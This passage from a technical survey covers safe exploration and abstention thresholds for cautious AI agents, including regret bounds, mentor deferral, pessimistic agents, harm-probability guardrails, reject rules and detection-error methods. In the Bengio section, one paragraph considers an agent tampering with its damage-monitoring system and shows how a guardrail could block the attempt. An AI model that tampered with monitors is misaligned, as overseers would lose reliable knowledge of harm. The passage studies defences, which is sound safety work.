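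| Toss a coin between refining and switching | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Refining gains nothing if model 2 is true, and switching gains nothing if model 1 is true. Only an agent that randomises can guarantee an expected gain under both, and the most it can guarantee is 1/2. Randomising is harmless here because the agent does at least as well as the fallback whichever action it draws. It seemed reckless in the worked case, where it gave the dangerous action a 2 per cent chance. An agent that applied maximin to the payoffs rather than the gains would switch, since that guarantees a payoff of 2.

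In the original worked case, abstaining yields 0 under both models, so the gain over the fallback equals the payoff and the agent abstains, as under maximin. In the variant where abstaining yields −8 under A and −4 under B, the agent keeps abstaining, as under Bewley's status quo rule, while a maximin agent hedges. Like Bewley's rule, this approach protects the agent only against doing worse than it does now, so for the whooping cranes, a policy that failed as badly as the old one would have counted as safe.

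Petrik and colleagues prove that the fairer comparison makes it NP-hard to find the best policy, and also to find the worst model for a single given policy. This is true even if the credible set is rectangular in the stronger sense, where the robust Bellman equation makes ordinary worst-case planning easy. The worst model must now be both bad for the new policy and good for the fallback. A transition that lowers the new policy's return may also lower the fallback's, so the worst model can't be found by treating each state separately.

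The problem becomes easy again if the agent knows exactly what happens under the fallback, because the fallback's value is then a fixed number and the agent only has to maximise the new policy's worst case. Petrik and colleagues suggest assuming this even when it is only roughly true. Their approximate method sets the error to zero for every action the fallback takes and keeps the full error for the rest.

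That is often reasonable, because most of the agent's data comes from using the fallback. For a system with ten states and two actions, their formula for the error requires about 2,600 observations of an action in a state to estimate the probabilities of the next states to within 0.1, at 95 per cent confidence for the whole system. (The error is the sum of the differences between the estimated and true probabilities, so it can be at most 2.) After six observations, the formula still allows any set of probabilities. An agent that has used its fallback for years may have thousands of observations of it and almost none of the contested action. But the shortcut removes models from the credible set, so the new policy may not be safe if the fallback's record is shorter than the agent thinks or conditions have changed.

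### When doing nothing is harmless

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) examines how much an agent can learn when its only protection is a null action. In each round the agent sees an input *x*, a list of *n* numbers describing the situation. It can abstain, in which case it gets a payoff of 0 and learns nothing, or commit to a policy it learned earlier. The payoff from committing is at most 1 and has no lower limit. The learned policy works well for familiar inputs, which lie near the origin, and the distance ‖*x*‖ from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. The payoff from committing changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between inputs, so similar inputs have similar payoffs.

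The agent's regret is how much worse it does in total over *T* rounds than if it had made the better choice every time. An algorithm succeeds if its expected regret grows more slowly than *T*, because its expected regret per round then shrinks to zero.

Many learning algorithms begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can cause infinite expected regret. Suppose that committing gives a reward of 1 − *L*‖*x*‖ and that the distance ‖*x*‖ of the first input exceeds *d* with probability 1/*d*, for every *d* above 1. If *L* is 1, half of all first inputs lie within distance 2, where committing loses less than 1. One in a thousand lies beyond distance 1,000, and one in a million beyond distance 1,000,000. Each tenfold increase in distance adds about 2.3 to the expected loss, and because the distance has no upper limit, the expected loss is infinite.

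An agent that waits a few rounds before its first trial, or makes that trial only with a fixed probability, has the same problem. The expected loss from a careless trial is infinite only if the inputs' average distance is infinite; otherwise it is finite, though it may still be enormous.

Caution has limits too, as their other impossibility theorem shows. Suppose every input lies at distance *T*, far from anything familiar, and two payoff functions are equally probable. Under the benign one, committing always pays 1. Under the harmful one it pays 1 − *L*‖*x*‖, which is 1 − *LT* for every input the agent will see. Both pay 1 at the origin and both change smoothly enough, so the agent's prior knowledge does not separate them. Until it commits, it sees only zeros, and the probability *q* that it ever commits is therefore the same under both. There are two cases:

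- If the agent commits at least once, it loses at least *LT* − 1 when the harmful function is true. Averaged over the two functions, its regret is at least (*LT* − 1)/2.
- If it never commits, it gives up 1 in every round when the benign function is true. Averaged over the two functions, its regret is *T*/2.

Weighting the cases by their probabilities gives

expected regret ≥ *q* × (*LT* − 1)/2 + (1 − *q*) × *T*/2 ≥ min( (*LT* − 1)/2, *T*/2 )

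At least one of the two functions must produce regret as high as this average, which grows in proportion to *T*, so no algorithm can succeed under both. (The published proof multiplies the minimum by the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*, which is zero for an agent that never commits. The weighted average avoids this gap.)

Liaw and Plaut describe permanent abstention as the optimal strategy here, but it fails by the same standard, since its regret is *T* if the benign function is true. Whether abstaining is better than a single trial depends on *L*. With 1,000 rounds and *L* = 1, an agent that commits once and then acts on what it sees has an average regret of 499.5 over the two functions, compared with 500 for an agent that never commits. The average with a trial is 4,999.5 if *L* is 10 and 49.5 if *L* is 0.1, while the average for abstaining stays at 500. The theorem proves that both choices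 can lead to high regret, and the agent still has to weigh the size of the possible loss from a trial against what it would give up by abstaining.

When some inputs are familiar, Liaw and Plaut's own algorithm does better. It draws a trusted region of radius ln *T* around the origin and divides it into small cubes. The agent always abstains outside the region. Inside, it commits in each cube until the results there show with high confidence that committing is harmful, then always abstains in that cube. The algorithm therefore learns by trial and error within the trusted region and relies on the smoothness assumption to limit the damage. With *L* = 1 and 1,000 rounds, a single trial can lose about 7.

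For inputs drawn independently from any fixed distribution, the expected regret grows no faster than

*T*^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)) × (ln *T*)^(*n*+1) + *T* × P(‖*x*‖ ≥ ln *T*)

leaving out constants. The second term is the cost of abstaining outside the region. Both terms grow more slowly than *T*, but the guarantee can take a long time to become useful. Even if each input is a single number, the first term is larger than *T*, the most that permanent abstention could cost, until the agent has played about 25 million rounds.

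The agent also has to know *L*, and the result would fail if a small change in the situation could turn a gain into a disaster. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, because a loss of any size becomes small compared with a long enough future. The trusted region therefore grows with *T*, so an agent that expects to operate for longer accepts larger single losses. That may suit an investor, but it is hard to accept if the losses are deaths.

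### Asking a mentor

A mentor can solve the problem of the two environments, because the agent can watch which action the mentor takes. Kosoy gives the agent a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how an advisor behaves in it. The advisor must be *sane*, meaning it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and takes a best action with at least some minimum probability. A sane advisor doesn't have to be good, and if no action is dangerous, even one that chooses at random is sane.

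The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis over a number of rounds. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action must be safe, since a sane advisor never takes an action that leads to a trap. Otherwise the agent lets the advisor choose and observes what it does. The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cut-off η.

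Kosoy uses 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, to measure how far ahead the agent looks. Total regret grows as the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the number of delegations grows as the 1/4 power. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the agent makes only about ten times as many requests for help.

If the cut-off η is high, the agent may discard the true hypothesis and then confidently take a fatal action. Lowering η reduces this risk, but the agent then keeps false hypotheses for longer and delegates more. Kosoy's best rate comes from lowering η slowly as the horizon grows.

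These guarantees are also informative only over long horizons. With eight hypotheses, two actions and an advisor that takes a best action at least half the time, the bound on regret is below the trivial maximum only when the horizon exceeds about two million rounds, ignoring a constant. This is partly because the bound rises steeply with the number of hypotheses. An agent might do much better than the bound in practice.

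Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use a list of hypotheses. In their model, each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all *T* rounds. Its regret is the mentor's chance of doing so minus its own.

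Plaut and colleagues require the total probability of a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided to approach zero, which is much stricter than requiring a small average regret. Suppose the mentor never causes a catastrophe and the agent causes one with probability 1/*T* in each round. As *T* grows, the agent's average shortfall per round shrinks to zero, but its chance of surviving all *T* rounds approaches about 37 per cent.

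The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people observe whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's choices. An assumption called *local generalization* lets the agent apply those choices to new inputs. If the mentor's action was right for one input, it is nearly right for a similar one, with a loss of at most *L* times the distance between the two inputs.

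Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that success is impossible in general. For any algorithm that asks for help less and less often, there are cases where the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. They get a positive result by limiting how complicated the mentor's policy can be. For example, if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite *Littlestone dimension*, both the total regret and the rate of asking approach zero. This dimension measures how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that knows the class.

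That condition excludes some simple policies, such as acting whenever a measurement exceeds an unknown threshold. An adversary can keep choosing inputs from the shrinking gap where the agent is still unsure. To cover such policies, Plaut and colleagues assume that inputs come from distributions that are not too concentrated, so inputs rarely land in a small gap.

Kosoy's agent can handle actions that change its later situation, and it can learn to outperform a mediocre advisor, but it needs a short list of hypotheses that includes the truth. Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't need such a list and can handle infinitely many possible inputs. However, it suits only problems where its actions don't affect which policy would do best later, and it is guaranteed only to be nearly as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent may have about the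 same.

Both also assume that somebody competent is available whenever the agent asks for help. Liaw and Plaut developed their approach partly because supervising every deployed AI system may be impractical. The mentor's experience may also be of little use for a policy that nobody has tried. For example, a doctor who has never prescribed a drug can only show the agent how to treat patients without it.

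### The pessimistic agent

The agent of Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combines a mentor with worst-case planning. It allows for a countable set of models, which can be infinite, and its models can depend on the entire past instead of only the current state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the true environment never gives a reward of exactly 0. In each round the agent goes through four steps:

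1. It ranks its models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until together they cover more than a share β of the total. These models form its credible set.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across this set.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates what such a mentor would earn in such a world.
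4. It lets the mentor choose if that figure beats its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

In the worked case at *p* = 0.04, model A alone covers 96 per cent of the probability. The agent therefore ignores B if β is 0.95, but includes B and plans for the harm if β is 0.97. A cut-off based on a cumulative share also works when probability is spread over many models. If 25 models each have a probability of 4 per cent, a rule that drops every model below 5 per cent would leave none, while β = 0.95 keeps 24.

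Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually reaches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of asking approaches zero. Their main safety result concerns *unprecedented events*, meaning anything that has never happened in the agent's history. Let E be such an event. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

the agent never causes E for the first time. Either the mentor causes it or it never happens. Here μ is the true model, w(μ) is its prior probability, and c_E is the prior probability of a particular false model divided by w(μ).

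The false model, μ_E, is a pessimistic twin of the truth. It makes exactly the same predictions as μ until E happens, and after that it predicts a reward of 0 forever. The proof uses the twin as follows:

1. As long as E has not happened, every observation is equally probable under μ and μ_E. The evidence can't favour one over the other, so the twin's posterior probability always stays at c_E times that of the truth.
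2. The true model rarely loses much credibility. The probability that its posterior ever falls to 1/*k* of its prior is at most 1/*k*.
3. The twin's posterior therefore probably stays above 1 − β. The models outside the credible set have less than 1 − β between them, so the twin must be inside it.
4. With the twin in the set, any policy that causes E now has a worst-case value of 0. The agent prefers any policy with a positive worst case, and if there is none, it lets the mentor choose.

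The truth and its twin are an extreme case of a disagreement that no acceptable experiment can settle, because the only test that could tell them apart is to cause the event E. The agent abstains although no one has told it that E is harmful, or even what E is. This is useful when designers can't list every disaster in advance.

However, the agent avoids unprecedented successes in the same way, because there is a pessimistic twin for the first use of a vaccine as well as for the first release of a pathogen. The agent depends on its mentor to try anything new first, but it can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

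The bound is also informative only if β is very close to 1. The twin's prior probability is c_E times w(μ), and 1 − β must be smaller than that. If the twin's prior probability is one in a thousand, the bound gives 99 per cent protection with β = 0.99999, but with β = 0.999 it guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a while at first, so that w(μ) is large when the agent takes over. But the evidence never changes c_E, so β must still be extremely high if the event is complicated to describe and the prior gives simple models more weight.

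Two further limits are more basic. First, the true model must be in the agent's set, or there is no twin to protect it. Cohen and Hutter make the set large enough for this to be plausible, but then nobody can compute what the agent would do unless the set is very simple. Second, their performance results describe only the distant future and don't give a rate, so the agent might rely on its mentor for any length of time.

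### Replacing the worst case with a large penalty

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get similar behaviour from an agent that maximises expected value. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is now the size of a large penalty. An agent used to high rewards therefore has little to gain from a new plan and a lot to lose. If it can keep earning 0.9, and a new plan would earn either 1 or −100 forever, it rejects the plan unless the probability of −100 is below about 0.1 per cent. When its best policy has an expected value of −1 or less, it hands control to a mentor.

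The agent also follows a mentor for short periods at random, which lets it learn what mentors know. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, with this schedule, the agent does at least about as well as its best mentor in all but roughly *T*^(2/3) of the first *T* rounds. The earlier agent had no such rate. They also prove that the agent's own policy never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has.

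The agent's need for mentors declines slowly. In round *t*, the agent starts a mentored period with probability *t*^(−1/3), and the period lasts ln *t* / (6(1 − γ)) rounds. If γ is 0.9, a mentor is in control about a fifth of the time around the millionth round, and about 3 per cent of the time around the billionth.

This agent is no easier to compute exactly, so any real version would have to use a learned approximation. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) works out when an approximation makes the same decision about deferring as the exact agent. The two agree if the exact value is farther from the threshold than

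(L + 1) × *b* + ζ

where *b* limits the error in the predicted probabilities of whole histories and ζ is the error in planning. Suppose L is 100, the prediction error is at most 1 per cent and planning is perfect. The margin is then 1.01, so with a threshold of −1 the approximation is sure to decide correctly only if the exact value is above 0.01 or below −2.01. Doubling the penalty to make the agent more cautious roughly doubles this zone of doubt, unless the predictions become twice as accurate.

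## Methods for setting the threshold between acting and holding back

The guarantees for cautious agents depend on numbers that someone must choose, such as Cohen and Hutter's β. A cautious agent usually needs two such numbers: the credibility cut-off and an *action threshold*, which sets how bad the outlook must be before the agent abstains.

An agent that maximises expected value weights every model by its probability, so it needs only an action threshold. A maximin agent needs a cut-off for how credible a model must be to count, and its action threshold then follows from the payoffs. The methods below set one or both of these numbers.

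### Break-even probabilities

The simplest way to set an action threshold is to start from the stakes. Take any two options, one bolder than the other. Let G be the amount by which the bolder option does better if model A is true, and L the amount by which it does worse if model B is true. The bolder option has the higher expected value when (1 − *p*)G is greater than *p*L, which means when

*p* < G / (G + L)

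| Comparison in the worked case | G | L | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act or hedge | 7 | 85 | 0.076 |
| Hedge or abstain | 3 | 5 | 0.375 |
| Act or abstain | 10 | 90 | 0.1 |

An expected-utility agent therefore acts below 0.076, hedges between 0.076 and 0.375, and abstains above 0.375. The figure of 0.1 matters only if the agent cannot hedge.

Only the ratio of L to G matters, so the agent doesn't have to measure payoffs in any particular unit, but it does need a reasonable estimate of that ratio. If acting under B lost 900 instead of 90, the agent would stop acting at 0.0078 instead of 0.076. Whether *p* is 3 or 5 per cent therefore matters less than whether the loss is 90 or 900, because at either value of *p* the agent would act if the loss were 90 and hold back if it were 900.

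Small errors in *p* near a break-even point reduce expected value only slightly, because the two options are almost equally good there. An agent that hedges when it should act, at a probability one percentage point below 0.076, loses only 0.92 in expected value.

### Chow's rejection rule

Similarly, a machine that recognises letters or images can either name the most probable class or "reject" the item and leave it to someone else. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (C. K. Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for choosing between the two, which follows from the same comparison of expected losses.

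Suppose a right answer costs nothing, an error costs *e* and a rejection costs *r*. If the most probable answer is right with probability *m*, giving that answer has an expected cost of (1 − *m*)*e*. The machine should reject when this is more than *r*, so when

1 − *m* > *r* / *e*

If an error is ten times as bad as a rejection, the machine should reject any item on which its chance of error exceeds 10 per cent. For items at that threshold, it rejects nine right answers for every error it avoids.

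If a right answer also brings a gain of *g*, the threshold becomes (*r* + *g*) / (*e* + *g*). In the worked case, *g* is 10, *e* is 90 and abstaining carries no penalty, so the threshold is again 0.1. A machine that sorts items into two classes with this threshold rejects items only when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.9, because above 0.9 it answers "B". The agent in the worked case has no equivalent answer, so it abstains whenever *p* is above 0.1.

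Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, derived a limit on how often such a rule will abstain:

rejection rate ≤ (error rate without rejections) / (rejection threshold)

If a machine would be wrong on 2 per cent of items when forced to answer them all, and it rejects those with an error probability above 10 per cent, it will reject at most 20 per cent of all items. An operator can use this limit to check in advance whether there will be enough people to handle the rejected items.

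Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the posterior probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, an agent whose estimates of *p* are consistently half the true value should stop acting when its estimate reaches 0.038, not 0.076. People can measure such a bias when a decision recurs and they see the results, but not for an irreversible action that no one has tried.

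### Cut-offs on posterior probability

One way to set the credibility cut-off is as a share of the total probability, as Cohen and Hutter do with β. If model B has probability *p* = 0.04, a maximin agent acts when it uses a 95 per cent set, which omits B, and abstains when it uses a 99 per cent set, which includes B.

Under this rule, a small change in *p* can flip the decision. Suppose the agent uses a 95 per cent set and new evidence raises *p* from 0.049 to 0.051. The expected value of acting falls only from 5.1 to 4.9, but the agent switches from acting to abstaining. It also never hedges, because acting has the best worst case when B is outside the set and abstaining does when B is inside it. An expected-utility agent would hedge whenever *p* is between 0.076 and 0.375.

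The cut-off also takes no account of how bad a model is. If acting under B lost 900, acting at *p* = 0.04 would have an expected value of −26.4, but an agent with a 95 per cent set would still act. When the only choice is between acting and abstaining, a cut-off agrees with expected value for just one ratio of loss to gain:

L / G = β / (1 − β)

A 95 per cent set is appropriate when the potential loss is 19 times the potential gain, and a 99 per cent set when it is 99 times the gain. Someone who uses 95 per cent out of habit is assuming the 19-to-1 ratio, perhaps without noticing.

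Splitting a model into variants can change which models enter a credible set, just as it can change an equal-weight prior. If an agent splits model A, at 96 per cent, into 96 variants at 1 per cent each, model B, at 4 per cent, becomes the most probable single model and enters any credible set first. An agent should therefore group models that recommend the same action for the same reason before it applies a cut-off.

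Cut-offs such as 95 and 99 per cent, which come from ordinary statistics, are far too loose for the safety guarantees that theorists have proved. If the pessimistic twin in Cohen and Hutter's bound has a prior probability of one in a million, the agent can limit its chance of causing an unprecedented event to 1 per cent only if 1 − β is at most 0.01 × 0.000001, or 10⁻⁸.

### A bound on the probability of harm

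*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail for AI systems that blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds an explicit limit, C. The estimate comes from the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, and a second explicit number, α, determines which theories count as plausible.

To apply the test, the agent ranks its theories by posterior probability. The *n*th theory is in the plausible set if

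P(theory *n* | data) ≥ α × sum over the *n* most probable theories of P(theory | data)

If theory A has a probability of 96 per cent and theory B has 4 per cent, B is in the set when α is 0.04 or less. The most probable theory is always in the set, and it is the only one there when α is 1.

Suppose α < δ × P(true theory), where P(true theory) is the prior probability of the theory that is in fact true. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

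P(harm | true theory, data) ≤ max over plausible theories of P(harm | theory, data)

The proof is short:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. Cohen and Hutter rely on the same fact.
2. The sum in the definition of the plausible set is never more than 1, so any theory with a posterior probability of at least α is in the set.
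3. The true theory therefore stays in the set, and the largest probability of harm across the set is at least as large as the true one.

The condition on α is demanding because the agent doesn't know which theory is true. It has to choose the smallest prior probability for which it wants protection and set α accordingly. If B's prior is 4 per cent and δ is 1 per cent, α must be below 0.0004, so a theory with a posterior probability of one in 2,500 can block an action. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million, α must be below 10⁻⁸, the figure in Cohen and Hutter's bound. If the true theory isn't on the list, no α is small enough.

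A small α can make the agent much too cautious, because some far-fetched theory will predict harm from almost anything. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. In a simulated game where some rewards end the episode, their guardrail rejected almost every action when α was near 0 and allowed frequent deaths when α was near 1.

The bound also does not determine C, so someone has to choose it. In the worked case, if harm is certain under B and impossible under A, the break-even probability between acting and abstaining suggests a C of 0.1. But C applies to one action at a time. Bengio and colleagues note that a 10 per cent chance of death at each of 25 steps gives about a 93 per cent chance of death over the whole episode. To keep the total below 1 per cent, the agent would need a limit of about 0.04 per cent per step.

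They also prove a version that doesn't need α. The agent multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, and picks the theory with the largest product. Once the agent has enough data, the probability of harm under the chosen theory is at least as high as the true probability. However, the theorem requires independent observations from a fixed source, which an agent doesn't get if it changes its behaviour as it learns. The theorem also doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

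In one of their examples, harm is damage that occurs under one theory and damage that the monitoring system records under a rival theory. The two make the same predictions as long as the monitoring works, so the evidence never changes their relative probability. An agent could tell them apart only by letting the monitoring fail, which is dangerous. With a small enough α, the plausible set probably contains both theories until then, so if tampering with the monitor also counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block even the agent's first attempt to tamper.

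### Detection error probabilities

Hansen and Sargent penalise models by their distance from a baseline, which replaces the credibility cut-off with a penalty θ. Few people could say whether 50 is a sensible value of θ. *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* (Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, 2003) therefore relates θ to the more familiar question of how easily a statistician with the available data could tell the worst-case model from the baseline. The agent should guard against models that cannot be reliably distinguished from the baseline using those data.

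The *detection error probability* measures this:

*d*(θ) = ½ × [P(test picks the worst-case model | baseline true) + P(test picks the baseline | worst-case model true)]

The test picks whichever model makes the data more probable. If *d* is 0.5, the test is no better than a coin toss, and if it is near 0, the test almost always finds the right model. The agent sets θ as follows:

1. It picks a trial value of θ and computes the robust policy and the worst-case model that goes with it.
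2. It calculates *d* for a sample as long as the real record, if necessary by simulating many such samples under each model.
3. If *d* is below a chosen minimum, the data would probably have exposed the worst-case model, so the agent raises θ and considers milder alternatives. If *d* is above the minimum, it lowers θ.

The earlier example of a procedure that fails in 0.1 or 0.2 per cent of trials shows how *d* works. After 4,000 trials, the agent expects four failures under the lower rate and eight under the higher one. The test picks the higher rate if there are six or more failures. It is wrong about 21 per cent of the time if the lower rate is true and 19 per cent if the higher rate is true, so *d* is about 0.20. For a rival rate of 0.4 per cent, *d* is only about 0.02. An agent with a minimum *d* of 0.10 would therefore guard against a rate of 0.2 per cent but not one of 0.4 per cent.

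Economists mostly use the method for models of growth and asset prices. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture, gives a formula for a case in which the worst-case model lowers the average of every quarter's shock by *w* standard deviations:

*d* = Φ(−*w*√T / 2)

T is the number of quarters and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. With 235 quarters of US data, *d* is 0.10 when *w* is about 0.167. Under the lecture's figures, this lowers consumption growth by less than a tenth of a percentage point per quarter. If shocks have permanent effects, however, this hard-to-detect difference leaves consumption after 60 years about 18 per cent lower than the baseline predicts.

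The lecture also shows why *d* is a better number to fix than θ. If consumption returns to a trend after each shock, θ must be about a fifth as large as it would otherwise be to give the same *d*. An agent that kept θ constant while changing its baseline would also change how much error it guarded against.

There is no agreed minimum for *d*. In *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002) propose only to set it to "a reasonable number". Anderson and colleagues describe shifts somewhat below 0.2 standard deviations as difficult to detect with 200 quarters of data, and a shift of 0.4 as easy. With that much data, *d* is about 0.08 for a shift of 0.2 and about 0.002 for a shift of 0.4. QuantEcon illustrates the method with *d* set to 0.10 and 0.03.

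Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, instead use ordinary hypothesis-testing conventions. They keep every alternative that a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would detect less than 80 per cent of the time. For a constant shift in the average, this gives a *d* of about 0.11, so the two approaches produce similar results.

Balter and Pelsser differ from Anderson and colleagues more in when they set the limit. Anderson and colleagues first solve a particular decision problem and then check whether its worst-case model is too easy to detect. Balter and Pelsser fix the set before considering any decision. They take T to be the future period over which the agent expects the baseline's structure to hold. In the constant case, quadrupling that period halves the largest shift the agent has to consider. *Minimizing Sensitivity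 to Model Misspecification* (2018) also uses a single value for each model, so that researchers can compare estimators on the same terms.

### Hard to detect is not the same as credible

The main objection to this method is that an implausible model can still be impossible to detect. If nobody has ever taken the contested action, a model under which it causes a disaster and a model under which it is harmless may fit the existing data equally well. The detection error probability is then 0.5, so no minimum can exclude the harmful model, even if its probability is one in a million. This is often the case when no affordable experiment exists. The method then admits the dangers that the agent can't test, without helping to decide which to take seriously.

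Anderson and colleagues acknowledge part of this. Their calculation compares two models that are equally probable at the start, and they describe the statistical problem as deliberately too simple. Hansen and colleagues also suspect that detection errors don't properly penalise the added complexity of a baseline model. A Bayesian would handle both problems through the prior.

The method can also exclude a model that the data support, because it uses the amount of data the agent has but not what the data show. In the example with 4,000 trials, it excludes a failure rate of 0.4 per cent because a test would usually detect it. But if the agent then counts 16 failures, that result is about 26,000 times as probable under the excluded rate as under the baseline of 0.1 per cent. The agent should then change its baseline rather than ignore the alternative. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification*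 sensibly recommends that researchers look for large errors with diagnostic checks and better modelling, and use robustness as insurance against small errors that are hard to detect.

The objection that the method ignores the stakes is right only about the minimum for *d*, which does not depend on the payoffs. The payoffs do shape the worst-case model, which makes the outcomes that hurt the agent most more probable, and the agent uses them again when it chooses a policy against that model. But the test gives equal weight to false alarms and missed dangers, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. In the worked case, the agent loses 90 from a missed danger and 10 from a false alarm. Using the same minimum for a portfolio and a nuclear plant therefore needs some other justification.

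Detection errors are most useful when the agent already has reason to use a model but is unsure of a number in it, such as a growth rate or a failure rate. Anderson and colleagues designed the method for that kind of problem. Their decision maker stops trying to improve the model because the data needed to rule out the alternatives would take too long to arrive. For rival explanations of an untried action, the agent needs prior probabilities or some other judgement of how plausible each one is.

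### Mixing expected value with the worst case

An agent that has some confidence in its probabilities can give weight to both expected value and the worst case:

score = (1 − *k*) × expected value + *k* × worst payoff

Ellsberg proposed a rule of this kind in 1961. The weight *k* shows how little the agent trusts its probabilities. If *k* is 0 it maximises expected value, and if *k* is 1 it follows maximin. At *p* = 0.04 the scores are:

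- Acting scores 6 − 96*k*.
- Hedging scores 2.68 − 7.68*k*.
- Abstaining scores 0.

The agent acts if the weight *k* is below 0.038, hedges if it is between 0.038 and 0.349, and abstains above that. Even slight distrust of the 4 per cent probability rules out acting, because acting has such a bad worst case. Hedging is best over a much wider range of weights than acting is, which makes it attractive to a group whose members agree on the payoffs but not on how far to trust the probabilities.

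The mix avoids the jump of a posterior cut-off, because the score changes smoothly with *p*. It also allows the agent to hedge. However, in this case it is the same as maximising expected value with a higher probability of harm:

*p*′ = *p* + *k*(1 − *p*)

With *k* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.04, for example, the agent chooses as if *p* were 0.136. Anyone who finds it hard to choose *k* can work out *p*′ and ask whether that probability seems reasonable.

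A weakness of this formula is that *p*′ approaches *k*, not zero, as *p* approaches zero. An agent with *k* = 0.1 will therefore never act while B remains on its list, even if B's probability is one in a billion. Harsanyi's objection to maximin also applies to the mix, although the agent now hedges instead of abstaining. The agent still needs a credibility cut-off to remove models this improbable from its list.

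### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed *info-gap theory* for people who have a best estimate but no idea how wrong it might be. They state the payoff they need, work out how far the estimate can be wrong before each option fails to deliver that payoff, and choose the option that tolerates the largest error.

Suppose the best estimate of *p* is 0.04 and the agent needs an expected value of at least 1. Acting delivers this until *p* reaches 0.09, hedging delivers it until *p* reaches 0.25, and abstaining never does. The agent therefore hedges, because hedging tolerates the largest error in the estimate. If the agent needed only 0, abstaining would be the most robust option because it delivers 0 whatever *p* is. If it needed more than about 2.4, acting would tolerate the largest error.

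The required payoff now serves as the threshold, so the method is most convincing when something outside the analysis sets that payoff. For example, a charity may need a certain income to pay its staff, or a law may set a minimum population for a protected species. Without such a requirement, the agent can get any of the three answers by adjusting the required payoff.

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician and the theory's best-known critic, argues that it is a version of Wald's maximin, since it looks for the worst case within each distance of the estimate. That matters little to someone who is happy to use maximin. He also objects that it searches outwards from an estimate that may be very poor. In this example, the hedge is robust only up to 0.25. If the true probability is 0.5, the hedge has an expected value of −1, which the agent could not tell from its estimate of 0.04. This objection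 is serious when the agent's uncertainty is as severe as the theory is meant to handle, because the agent then has little reason to search near its estimate rather than elsewhere.

### An ordered procedure

The following procedure combines the methods above, with the least controversial steps first. None of the works discussed proposes it as a whole. Suppose that in the worked case one adviser puts *p* at 1 per cent and another at 15 per cent.

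1. **Compute the break-even probabilities.** Estimate what every option pays under every model, including the fallback. In this case the agent should act below 0.076 and abstain above 0.375.
2. **Compare them with the range of credible probabilities.** If the whole range lies on one side of each break-even point, the advisers agree about what to do and the agent can stop. The range from 1 to 15 per cent crosses 0.076, so it has to continue.
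3. **Check again for an affordable experiment.** Calculate what a test would be worth and ask whether useful information will arrive without one.
4. **Set the credibility cut-off from the stakes.** Group similar models, then keep any harmful model whose probability could reach the lowest break-even point. With a loss of 90, that means 0.076, and with a loss of 900 it means 0.0078. If several harmful models each fall below the cut-off, add their probabilities before dropping them. Detection errors can help to set ranges for numbers within a model, but they shouldn't decide whether an untested danger is plausible.
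5. **Choose the option with the best expected value at the worst credible probability.** At 15 per cent, acting has an expected value of −5, hedging 1.8 and abstaining 0, so the agent hedges. If nobody can defend any upper limit on *p*, the agent is left with plain maximin, which is reasonable only if the possible loss is intolerable and the agent can do without the gain.
6. **Allow for repetition.** If the agent will face the same choice many times, set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the decisions.
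7. **Record what would change the decision and when to review it.** This matters most if the agent abstains, because it may then see no evidence that it was too cautious.

The agent should then change its inputs one at a time. The table shows how some of these changes affect an expected-utility agent in the worked case.

| Change | Act below | Abstain above | Choice at *p* = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
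| None | 0.076 | 0.375 | Act |
| Acting loses 180 under B | 0.038 | 0.375 | Hedge |
| Acting gains 5 under A | 0.023 | 0.375 | Hedge |
| Abstaining costs 2 under both models | 0.076 | 0.625 | Act |
| Hedging loses 50 under B | 0.1 | 0.1 | Act |

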